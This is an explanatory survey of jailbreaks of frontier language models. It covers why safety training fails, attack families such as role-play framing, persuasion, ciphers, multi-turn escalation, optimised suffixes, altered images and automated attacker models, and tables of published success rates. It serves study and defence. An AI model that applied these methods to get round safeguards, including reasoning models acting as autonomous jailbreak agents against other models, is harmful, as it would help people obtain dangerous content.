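# Jailbreaks of frontier generative models: the main attack families and how well any model resists them

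## What is a jailbreak, and why can a model trained to refuse still comply?

A jailbreak is an input or technique that gets a generative model to produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Generative models are AI systems that produce text, computer code or images on request. The public uses the best-known ones, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, through chat applications, and businesses use them through a programming interface (API). The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Their developers try to stop them from helping people build weapons, break into computers or commit fraud. Users began sharing ways around these limits on social media soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, and academic studies followed within months.

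The limits give way partly because of how a language model produces text in the first place.

### From scores to words

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a fragment of one. At each step it takes in the request and everything it has written so far, and computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function by the name of softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If *z*ᵢ is the logit of token *i*, the token's probability is

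*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Sampling settings change the draw: "temperature", for example, divides all the logits by a constant, so that a high value gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

Suppose that only three tokens could open the reply to a harmful request. Two begin a helpful answer and have logits of 2 and 1, and the third begins a refusal and has a logit of 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. If the refusal token's logit is raised to 7, a refusal becomes about 99% likely and the two helpful openings share the remaining 1% or so. But their logits are unchanged, and softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

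The probability of a whole answer is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Each of these probabilities depends on all the text before that token, no matter who wrote it.

### What safety training changes

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text and picks up most of its knowledge, including dangerous material. Safety training then teaches it to decline harmful requests, usually through a combination of methods. Supervised fine-tuning makes each token of a set of example answers, including refusals, more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes its own answers, which receive scores derived from human preferences, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and raises the probability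 of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

This training has a large effect on plain requests. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested versions of two small models from before and after the training on 330 harmful instructions. The share of instructions that got harmful answers fell from 68.6% to zero for Meta's Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 2.1% for Google's Gemma-7B.

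### The layers around the model

Commercial services combine safety training with other defences. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts defences by where they act, which is roughly the order in which they apply to a request. A filter may screen the request before the model reads it. The system prompt, standing instructions that the developer or a business customer places ahead of the conversation, can tell the model what to decline. The next defence is safety training, which has changed the model's own parameters. Some defences work while the model is generating the answer, by lowering the logits of unsafe tokens or by cutting the answer off, and a last filter can check the finished text. The filters are often classifiers, which are separate, usually smaller models that can block requests or answers.

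According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 ships with cybersecurity classifiers, and customers can have requests that the classifiers refuse re-run on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), Claude Mythos 5.2 is open only to organisations that Anthropic has verified, and they must accept that Anthropic keeps the data for 30 days. The notes also say that since October 2026, a business that resells access can tell Anthropic which of its customers sent each request, so that if monitoring leads to a restriction or ban, Anthropic can apply it to one customer rather than the whole business.

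Together these layers make up a model's safeguards. Test results are harder to interpret with several layers, because a classifier may still block an attack that gets past the trained refusal, and a tester can't tell from a refusal alone which layer produced it.

### What counts as a jailbreak

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) defines a jailbreak as a prompt crafted to bypass safeguards and elicit what the system would normally refuse to provide. Xu and colleagues define it formally. An attacker applies a transformation *T* to a harmful request *P* that the model refuses, and the jailbreak succeeds if the model's reply to the altered request *T*(*P*) fulfils the intent of *P*. The judge, whether a person or another model, compares the reply with the original request because the altered one may hide the attacker's aim.

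Researchers define a successful jailbreak in different ways. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, counted any on-topic reply to a forbidden request and did not score its accuracy. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, counted a reply only if two separate judging models both rated it seriously harmful. The usual measure, the attack success rate, can mean either the share of individual attempts that work or the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt works. The second figure is always at least as high as the first when every request gets the same number of attempts.

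A universal jailbreak is one technique that unblocks a wide range of harmful requests. Safety testers give it special attention because an attacker can reuse it instead of starting afresh with each question. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a jailbreak as universal if its success rate exceeds 75% in at least one of the areas of misuse under test. This threshold is a convention, and a jailbreak that exceeds it in one area may fail in another. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 summary of two years of government testing, uses the term in the looser sense. Every system the AI Security Institute had tested by then was still vulnerable to some form of bypass.

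### What the attacker can reach

The most limited attacker can only send text. Wei and colleagues assumed such an attacker in their tests, one who used a chat window and could not see the model's parameters or change the system prompt or earlier messages.

Depending on the service, an API customer may also be able to choose sampling settings, see the probabilities of likely tokens, add a number to the logits of chosen tokens (logit bias), or write the opening of the model's answer and have the model continue it (prefilling). Some services let customers fine-tune a model on their own examples. These features have legitimate uses, but developers have been withdrawing some of them. In 2024, Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic offered prefilling for Claude. Claude Opus 5 rejects non-default sampling settings, and Anthropic warns that requests that set them or prefill an answer can fail on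 Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026.

Anyone who holds a model's weights (its parameters) can do all of this and also retrain the model or read its internal states. The outer layers offer little protection for an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Struppek and colleagues point out that a user who runs the model locally can switch the filters off, leaving only the training as a defense. A success rate from an experiment on downloaded weights is therefore weak evidence about a chat service, which limits what attackers can do and has more defenses.

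### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Wei and colleagues offered the first influential account of why safety training fails, and they traced jailbreaks to two causes.

One reason a model trained to refuse can still comply is that its training objectives can conflict. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe. An attacker can write a request so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text implausibly. The model's heavy training against both may outweigh its safety training.

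The other cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers far more than safety training does, so a model learns abilities that its safety training doesn't address. Wei and colleagues give the example of Base64, a standard way of encoding text for computers. GPT-4 had evidently learned from its pretraining data to read Base64 and follow instructions written in it. Its safety training probably included few or no harmful requests in Base64, so the model could follow such a request instead of refusing it.

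To test the idea, Wei and colleagues ran 30 methods, including an unaltered control, against OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful prompts from the developers' own red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. The developers had used such examples to inform safety training, so this was a demanding test. Asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the prompts and Claude v1.3 with none. The best single method, a combination of several simple ideas, raised this to 94% for GPT-4, and the best for Claude reached 84%. For every prompt, at least one method worked on each model. The researchers then tested the three strongest methods on 317 new prompts they had not looked at beforehand. At least one of the three worked on 96% of these prompts for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. Wei and colleagues call this an adaptive attack, but the figures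 give the best result from a fixed list of methods, which is a milder test than an attacker who studies a defence and redesigns the attack around it.

Two controls support the explanation from competing objectives. Dictating how the answer should begin worked on 22% of the prompts against GPT-4, but on only 6% when the dictated opening was a neutral greeting. Rules that excluded the usual phrases of refusal worked on 25%, while the reverse of those rules worked on none. A comparison between models supports the explanation from mismatched generalisation. The encoding attack succeeded on 34% of prompts with GPT-4 but on only 3% with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, because the smaller model could not read the request and its replies were mostly too confused to classify.

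Wei and colleagues concluded that scale would not fix either problem. A larger model has more abilities that safety training must cover, and the conflict between objectives is part of the training goal itself, which rewards the model for staying close to its pretrained version even while it is being trained to refuse. They argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. Patching one weakness at a time did not look promising either. Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack in the test, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them, but for every prompt, some other method still worked.

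All three models are long out of date and the success rates are from 2023, but the explanation has held up better. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) covers 28 jailbreaks, most of them developed by experienced red-teamers against deployed safeguards, and 19 disguised the text with a cipher. The collection isn't a complete survey, but it suggests that mismatched generalisation was still worth exploiting three years later. Evidence for the mechanism remains indirect because outsiders cannot inspect how commercial developers train their models, a limit that Wei and colleagues acknowledged. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) refines the same two causes by the kinds of language that each stage of training covers, and still describes the reasons for particular failures as insufficiently understood.

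### Safety training that acts on the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues looked for the weakness in the answer itself. In their tests, refusals were highly uniform: Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma used a single phrase in 96.7%. They then took the base models, which had no safety training, and forced each answer to start with a refusal phrase. With the most effective phrase, harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for the Llama base model and from 85.4% to 1.0% for the Gemma base model. Because a base model has only learned to continue text, it will continue refusing once its answer starts with a refusal. Safety training can therefore achieve nearly all of its visible effect by changing how answers begin.

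To find out whether it does, the researchers compared each safety-trained model with its base model, token by token, along a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution *P* lies from another, *Q*:

*D*(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σᵢ *P*(*i*) log [*P*(*i*) / *Q*(*i*)]

The divergence is zero when the two models agree. It was high over the first few tokens of a harmful answer and much lower after them, where the safety-trained model predicted much the same text as the model with no safety training. Qi and colleagues call this shallow safety alignment. In the extreme case, if training cut the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero, the whole answer would also have zero probability, even if every later token were certain to follow once the first was in place.

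This outcome is a natural result of how models are trained. Supervised fine-tuning contains no answers that begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal, because people don't write example answers that way. In RLHF the model receives scores on its own answers, and once it always opens with a refusal, it hardly ever produces the harmful beginnings that would be penalized.

Several known attacks then look like different ways of getting past the same few tokens. One supplies the start of a harmful answer. Another varies the sampling settings, which can produce a compliant opening by chance. A third uses a search program to find a string of characters, called an optimised suffix, that makes a compliant opening more probable when added to the end of the request. To test this explanation, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 artificial examples in which an answer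 starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. The attack success rates below are the shares of harmful requests for which the attack worked, before and after that training.

| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Optimised suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
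| Optimised suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct requests | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The model became only slightly less useful in general, and its win rate on a standard comparison fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The gains were uneven, though. The optimised suffix still worked on almost a fifth of the requests, which suggests that shallowness is only part of what that attack exploits.

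Later studies mostly confirm the pattern but disagree somewhat about its cause. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to how supervised fine-tuning works. Training pushes up the correct token's logit in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's current probability. A base model gives the opening of a refusal a low probability, so training pushes hard there. Once a refusal is under way, the base model already expects the rest, so little is left to learn. Measurements on two Llama base models loosely support this explanation. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions, for both refusals and harmful answers, but only to about one half, whereas the mathematical proof assumes near-certainty. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) puts more weight on another effect,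 in which early tokens influence every later prediction and so receive training signal from all of them. Under either explanation, supervised fine-tuning and DPO share the problem.

Lyu and colleagues also found that a short harmful passage could make an answer turn harmful even after a long stretch of refusal. A deeper refusal at the start is therefore not enough to make a model safe, because the model has to be able to recover at any point.

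Some newer training methods come closer to this. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), training in stages suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly as standard DPO, and the advantage held well past the opening of the response. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) reports a change that persists through the model's reasoning and final answer. *ShallowDefend* (2026) has the model assess the conversation before it replies, which shifts the effect of training from the first token to the assessment. But the gains vary by model. The method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) cut the average success rate of supplied openings from 49.6% to 21.7% across five models, though the rate for one of them, Llama3-8B, stayed above 83%. The weakness is still widespread in released models. Struppek and colleagues used supplied openings to get harmful answers from all 50 open-weight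 models they tested.

It is harder to tell how far this holds for closed frontier models. Qi and colleagues chose Llama-2 and Gemma because they judged that these models' safety training was closest to that of commercial models, which was only a guess, though a reasonable one in 2024.

### The knowledge stays in the model

In all these accounts, safety training makes a harmful answer unlikely without deleting the knowledge behind it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, relays a description of safety training as often being a "wrapper" around abilities that remain intact.

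Fine-tuning can quickly remove a model's refusals, which is the most direct evidence that safety training leaves its harmful abilities in place. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. After six updates, the share of harmful requests it answered had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. So few updates are more likely to have removed a habit of refusing than to have taught the model eleven categories of wrongdoing. Consistent with this, the largest changes were in the first few tokens. When the researchers limited how far those early tokens could shift, similar fine-tuning left the rate at 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the limit.

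*DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) translated the internal states of small Qwen models into words while the models were refusing requests. It found concepts that belong to the harmful task, such as "credentials" during a refusal to help with unauthorised access. It also compared models with the same safety training and almost identical refusal rates. Those previously trained on harmful examples generally kept more of these concepts accessible, and they began to comply sooner when trained on harmful material again. The models are small and old by current standards, with at most 7 billion parameters, but the experiment clearly demonstrates that two models can refuse about equally often and still differ internally.

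Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2025) found the same thing on a larger scale with a harmless subject, cultural values. In *The Alignment Veto*, they compared 26 models with 1.53 million survey responses from 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. When a model declined to answer a question, its logits often matched the survey responses better than its freely given answers did. They describe the main mechanism as "suppression rather than erasure".

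A model that complies may still have recognised the harm. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) draws on earlier findings that information about harmfulness can survive inside a model that produces harmful answers, so recognising harm and refusing appear to be separate processes. In *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), the internal signal of harmfulness grew stronger as a harmful answer went on, although refusal breaks down once such an answer has begun. The signal was clearest at the markers that open the model's turn and faint in the words it was writing. A defensive system that reads this signal could stop an answer that the model would finish on its own.

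If the weakness is that refusal training only suppresses dangerous knowledge, a developer could instead filter that knowledge out of the pretraining data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes 6.9-billion-parameter models, trained on filtered data, that withstood 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on text about biological threats. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* reported that filtering worked well and selectively for protein models, but that the effect might not last once someone fine-tunes them. Filtering also has to happen before the expensive part of training, and it suits narrow bodies of dangerous knowledge better than abilities such as programming or persuasion, which a general-purpose model needs for ordinary work.

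## What kinds of jailbreak are known, and which still work?

Safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model, and attackers have found many ways to reach it. Xu and colleagues catalogue 34 methods published between 2023 and 2025. The known attacks fall into about eight families based on the weakness they exploit, although many real attacks combine several.

A method can go out of date quickly. Xu and colleagues tested 13 of the methods against ten models, using harmful requests from the public HarmBench collection. The table shows the share of attempts that worked against one older model and two newer ones. All three models are now well behind the frontier, but the comparison covers most of the families under the same conditions.

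| Weakness exploited | Method (year) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | o1-mini | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False framing, with a harmless task as cover | ReNeLLM (2023) | 83.0% | 68.5% | 79.5% |
| Persuasion | PAP (2024) | 62.5% | 10.0% | 15.0% |
| Disguise by cipher | CipherChat (2023) | 9.5% | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| Disguise by translation | MultiJail (2023) | 68.5% | 2.0% | 17.0% |
| Gradual conversation | ActorBreaker (2024) | 70.0% | 53.0% | 35.5% |
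| Splitting the task | DrAttack (2024) | 26.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Optimised string | LLM-Adaptive (2024) | 95.0% | 0.0% | 5.0% |
| Search by an attacking model | PAIR (2023) | 67.5% | 16.5% | 14.0% |

### False framing and role-play

The oldest jailbreaks misstate the purpose of a request. The user may present it as fiction, role-play or professional research. This works because the same information can be used for a crime, a novel or a safety course, and the model cannot verify the user's purpose.

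The role-play templates that once circulated widely now fail almost every time against strong models, but a framing written for a particular request can still succeed. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a small test with five conversations for each of three models, an academic framing got the same harmful request past both Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in the first round. Other framings give the model a task, such as programming, that produces the harmful content along the way. ReNeLLM, which does this, was the most successful of the 13 methods tested against both o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but it never worked against Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max.

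### Persuasion

Persuasion attacks state the harmful request openly and add a reason to grant it. In 2024, Zeng and colleagues introduced PAP, a method that automatically rewrites harmful requests using human persuasion techniques.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, isolated the effect of persuasion by pairing each prompt that used a persuasion principle with a control of similar length and tone that did not. They tested seven principles from social psychology, including authority, commitment and group identity, on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. All the prompts asked for help making one of six regulated substances. The researchers ran 500 conversations for each combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type, or 126,000 in total.

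Average compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with persuasion. It rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the increase was statistically significant in 19. Commitment, where the model first complies with an easier related request, had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%. Liking, which relies on praise, raised it only from 19% to 26%. The researchers advise against ranking the principles on these figures because the results depended heavily on the wording of each prompt.

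The baseline is high because the researchers chose substances on which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. The experiment therefore measures how much persuasion changes compliance with requests that the models already grant some of the time, and it is weaker evidence about requests that models firmly refuse. The three models are also the smaller ones in their developers' ranges.

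Meincke and colleagues are not certain why persuasion works on a language model. They suggest that models learn to defer to experts and keep to commitments because people so often do so in human writing, and that human feedback then rewards polite, cooperative answers. All three models reasoned before answering, and their reasoning sometimes mentioned that the user was flattering them, but compliance still rose. In an earlier experiment on the older GPT-4o mini, the same team found a much larger rise, from 33.4% to 72.1%. That experiment also used an easier request, so the newer models' reasoning may not explain their smaller rise.

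### Disguised text and divided tasks

Attackers have disguised requests with ciphers, less common languages and scrambled words, which hide the request from the safeguards but leave it readable to the model. CipherChat and MultiJail, both from 2023, exploit the same gap in safety training as the Base64 attack, and here too a more capable model can be the easier target. CipherChat worked on 42.5% of attempts against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 9.5% against the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. But it worked on only 0.5% against o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, so a developer can close this gap without making the model less capable.

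An attacker can also divide a harmful task into parts that look innocent on their own, so that a safeguard examining each part separately finds nothing to block. *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2026) recounts that researchers were spreading the parts over several turns of a conversation by 2024. DrAttack puts them all into one prompt. It succeeded on only 2.5% of attempts against each of the two newer models in the table, but in those attempts the model had to put the parts back together itself. This kind of success rate would not include attackers who ask the harmless questions separately and combine the answers themselves.

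### Long or gradual conversations

In a gradual attack, the user starts with harmless questions and moves towards the forbidden subject over several turns. Russinovich and colleagues described the approach in 2024 under the name Crescendo. Each request goes only slightly further than what the model has already accepted, and the model's earlier answers become part of the text it is continuing. Xu and colleagues add that safety training consists mostly of short, single exchanges, so it covers long dialogues less well.

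According to the literature review in Young (2025), *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, human testers using several turns succeeded on over 70% of HarmBench requests, while automated single-message attacks stayed below 10% in the same setting. In tests by Xu and colleagues, ActorBreaker was one of only two methods that worked on at least a quarter of attempts against every model. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer interactions.

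### Optimised strings and altered images

Optimised strings, like the suffixes Qi and colleagues tested, usually mean nothing to a human reader. Zou and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023. Their program uses an open-weight model's parameters to calculate how changing each token would affect the chance of a compliant answer, and keeps the changes that help. Early success rates were around 30% to 50%.

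Such strings are easy to detect because they don't read like language. A filter can measure this with perplexity, which for a text of *n* tokens is

PPL = exp[ −(1/*n*) Σᵢ log *p*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁) ]

where *p* is the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it. If every token has a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. If every token has a probability of one in ten thousand, it is 10,000. Ordinary prose is fairly predictable and gets a low value, while a random-looking string gets a high one.

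LLM-Adaptive combines an optimised string with readable text. It succeeded on more than 90% of attempts against six of the ten models that Xu and colleagues tested, and on 5% or fewer against the other four. It also used the most tokens of any method, averaging about 444,000 for each harmful goal, compared with fewer than 900 for the method that used the fewest.

An attacker can adjust an image more finely than text, because an image is a grid of numbers rather than a series of separate words. A program can alter the model's response by changing those numbers too slightly for a person to notice. Other attacks put the harmful request in the image as text, where safety training on written requests may not cover it.

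In an experiment at Florida International University, altered images nearly doubled the number of harmful answers from BLIP-2 (Zimmerman, 2026, *FIU researchers reveal how altered images can bypass AI safeguards*). BLIP-2 is a research model far from the frontier, so this figure is a poor guide to how often an attack on commercial services would succeed. However, *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) reports that the gap in safety between text and images also affects widely used models.

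### Automated search by an attacking model

Attackers can also use a model to write jailbreak prompts. In PAIR, which Chao and colleagues published in 2023, an attacking model rewrites the prompt in response to the target's refusal. TAP, published by Mehrotra and colleagues the same year, explores several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones. Automation lets both methods try many versions of a request with little effort, and the attack succeeds if the target fails to refuse any one of them.

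Hagendorff and colleagues used as attackers four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Each attacker held ten-turn conversations with nine target models about 70 harmful requests. In at least one pairing of attacker and target, 68 of the 70 requests drew an answer with the highest harm rating (97.14%, the study's headline success rate). For individual targets, the share of requests that drew such an answer ranged from 2.86% for Claude 4 Sonnet to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.

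When the researchers used a non-reasoning model as the attacker, only four of 900 answers reached the highest rating. They concluded that reasoning ability is essential to this kind of attack, and they warn that each new generation of models could weaken the safeguards of earlier ones. But one of the four reasoning models, Qwen3 235B, succeeded on only 12.86% of the requests, largely because it kept revealing its tactics to the target. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated to cover later work, reports that models with only a billion parameters can jailbreak much larger ones after special training. Such training can apparently make up for a lack of general reasoning ability.

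Developers run the same kind of search on their own models. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to look for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

### How the families compare on recent Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) compared several attack families on three more recent models: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1. Franco, of the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, ran the attacks with HackAgent, an automated red-teaming program. The test set held 7,826 harmful intents, which are short statements of what an attacker wants, in ten categories.

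HackAgent used four families of attack: TAP, PAIR, PAP and h4rm3l. PAP here rewrites a request once, without access to the target's reply. h4rm3l applied six fixed disguises and templates, including encodings, split text and role-play. An open-weight model without refusals served as the attacker.

A fast automatic scorer flagged possible successes, and five models from different developers then judged them: DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra Pro, Grok 4.6 and Qwen3.8 Max. An attempt counted as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five rated the answer harmful. Gemini confirmed 20.0% of the flagged attempts and the other four between 58.3% and 66.5%, so Gemini was probably often the dissenter in four-to-one verdicts. Because the panel saw only flagged attempts, it could remove the scorer's false alarms but not recover jailbreaks the scorer had missed.

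| Attack family | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP (tree search) | 667 of 7,826 (8.5%) | 393 of 7,826 (5.0%) | 685 of 7,826 (8.8%) |
| PAIR (repeated rewriting) | 333 of 4,346 (7.7%) | 177 of 3,766 (4.7%) | Not completed |
| PAP (one-shot persuasion) | 235 of 7,826 (3.0%) | 33 of 7,826 (0.4%) | 597 of 7,826 (7.6%) |
| h4rm3l (fixed disguises) | 80 of 46,956 (0.17%) | 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) | Not run |
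| All families run | 1,315 of 66,954 (2.0%) | 620 of 66,374 (0.9%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.2%) |
| TAP and PAP only | 902 of 15,652 (5.8%) | 426 of 15,652 (2.7%) | 1,282 of 15,652 (8.2%) |

The totals of 1,315, 620 and 1,282 harmful completions count successful attempts. One intent can contribute several, so the totals are not shares of the 7,826 intents. Under TAP, an attempt is a whole search, which can include many prompts. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each faced more than 66,000 attempts, most of them with fixed disguises that hardly ever worked, while Fable 5.1 faced fewer than 16,000. Only the last row of the table compares all three models on the same attacks and intents.

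Fixed disguises barely work on the two models tested with them. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* includes many ciphers, but red-teamers had developed most of its jailbreaks against particular safeguards, whereas h4rm3l applies the same transformations to every request. The h4rm3l result is therefore evidence against off-the-shelf disguises, but a skilled attacker may still find one useful as part of a larger attack.

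TAP and PAIR, the two methods that revise their prompts based on the target's replies, produced 76% of the confirmed jailbreaks of Opus 4.8 and 92% of those of Fable 5. Most of their successes came in the first step or two, so they seem to have worked by finding a suitable framing early. Their advantage almost disappeared against Fable 5.1, where one-shot persuasion was only about a percentage point behind.

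Franco traces part of the difference between the models to how often they replied. In the TAP and PAP tests, Opus 4.8 returned some text on 91.0% of attempts, Fable 5 on 56.1% and Fable 5.1 on 76.4%. Among attempts that drew a reply, TAP had fairly similar success rates of 10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1. PAP's rates still differed, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1. Franco concludes that Fable 5 did better against TAP mostly because it declined more often. An empty reply is still a failure for the attacker, whether it came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

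The newest of the three models was thus the easiest to jailbreak overall, though not in every area. Under TAP, the success rate for child-safety intents fell from 10.2% with Fable 5 to 5.5% with Fable 5.1. Under persuasion (PAP), the rate for criminal and economic intents rose from 0.5% to 15.7%. Across both attacks together, each model had a different weakest area. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, with an attack success rate of 26.7%, while both Fable models were close to zero there. Fable 5 did worst on misinformation, at 21.7%, and Fable 5.1 on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%. An organisation that upgrades to a new version can't assume its old test results still apply.

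The comparison between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 has a serious weakness, which Franco acknowledges: the Fable 5.1 tests took place months later and used a newer attacking model. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should have raised all the rates about equally, and should not have made child-safety attacks less successful. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because a better writer might improve persuasion the most. A one-shot attack depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a search can recover from a poor first draft. Nobody has run the new attacker against Fable 5, which would settle the question, so Franco defends only the direction of the change and not its exact size.

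The ranking of the other two models also depends on the judging rule. Fable 5 was the most robust under every rule Franco applied, but if one or two votes out of five are enough, Opus 4.8 does slightly worse than Fable 5.1. No one has checked the verdicts by hand on a large scale. In a small sample of Fable 5.1's answers to persuasion, about a fifth opened with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the harmful content, which supports the panel's verdicts.

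These results are compatible with the *AI Security Leaderboard*, which found no universal jailbreak for Opus 4.8 or Fable 5. HackAgent wrote a new prompt for each intent and still succeeded on only a small share of them, far below the leaderboard's 75% threshold.

### Model size and extended reasoning

A model's size and the time it spends reasoning might protect it from jailbreaks. Young examined both in December 2025 by repeating an earlier study of TEMPEST, an attack by Zhou and Arel. In TEMPEST, an attacking model holds several conversations with the target in parallel, abandons the unpromising ones and changes its approach when the target resists. The original study reported success rates of 97% to 100% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B.

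Young ran the attack on ten models from eight developers, using the same 100 harmful requests for each. A request counted as a success if any conversation about it produced an answer with the highest harm rating. The attack succeeded on 96% to 100% of the requests for six models. The success rates for the other four were 78% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, 73% for GPT-OSS 120B, 55% for MiniMax M2 and 42% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

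Model size made no clear difference to the attack success rate. Gemma 3, with 12 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion, were both jailbroken on every request. Across the ten models, the correlation between size and success rate was −0.12, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Ten models are too few to rule out a modest effect, and their developers train them differently. The two GPT-OSS models offer a closer comparison because they share a developer. The larger has almost six times as many parameters, but its attack success rate was only five percentage points lower.

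Reasoning seemed to matter more. Attacks succeeded on 97% of requests to the standard version of Kimi K2 and 42% of requests to the Thinking version, and the average number of turns before a success rose from 1.6 to 17.2. Young treats this as a controlled test of reasoning on the same architecture, but it covers only one pair of models. The developer released them separately, so other differences in training may explain part of the gap.

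Other evidence on whether reasoning helps is mixed. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that newer models resist jailbreaks better partly because they reason about safety before answering. But Fortune (2025) reported on Chain-of-Thought Hijacking, an attack that uses a model's reasoning steps to hide harmful instructions and succeeded more than 80% of the time in some tests. Young proposes that reasoning helps against general attacks, because it gives the model time to detect a false framing, but becomes a weakness when the attack targets the reasoning itself. This would reconcile most of the findings, though it is based on only one pair of models.

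The test also raises doubts about how much conversation length matters. Successful jailbreaks of the six weakest models took an average of 1.0 to 3.6 turns, so the opening message was often enough. In *ADVERSA*, three of the four jailbreaks likewise came in the first round. Longer exchanges mattered for the four more resistant models, which took about 10 to 23 turns on average.

Young's success rates are probably somewhat too high. DeepSeek V3.1 wrote the attacks, judged the answers, and was also one of the ten targets. A separate safety classifier agreed with its judgments on 78.8% of a sample of 500 conversations, and in most of the disagreements DeepSeek had called the answer harmful and the classifier had not. None of the ten targets was a closed flagship model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the rates of nearly 100% do not describe those models.

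### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attack is more dangerous if a prompt written for one model also works on others. Xu and colleagues tested this by writing prompts against four models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and then sending the same prompts to three smaller open-weight models. If α is the success rate on the original model and η the rate on the new one, the transfer ratio is

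γ = η / α

A ratio near 1 means that the attack works almost as well on the new models. LLM-Adaptive had the highest average success rate on them, 43.4%, but its ratio was 0.46, so it lost more than half its effectiveness. Persuasion reached 35.8% with a ratio of 0.90. Ciphers hardly transferred, with a success rate of 3.7% and a ratio of 0.14.

Xu and colleagues attribute the pattern to what the models have in common. Every language model tends to continue a text once it has begun, and most accept a task that looks harmless, so attacks that use these tendencies carry over from one model to another. A cipher attack is less likely to carry over because it relies on the particular abilities and training gaps of one model.

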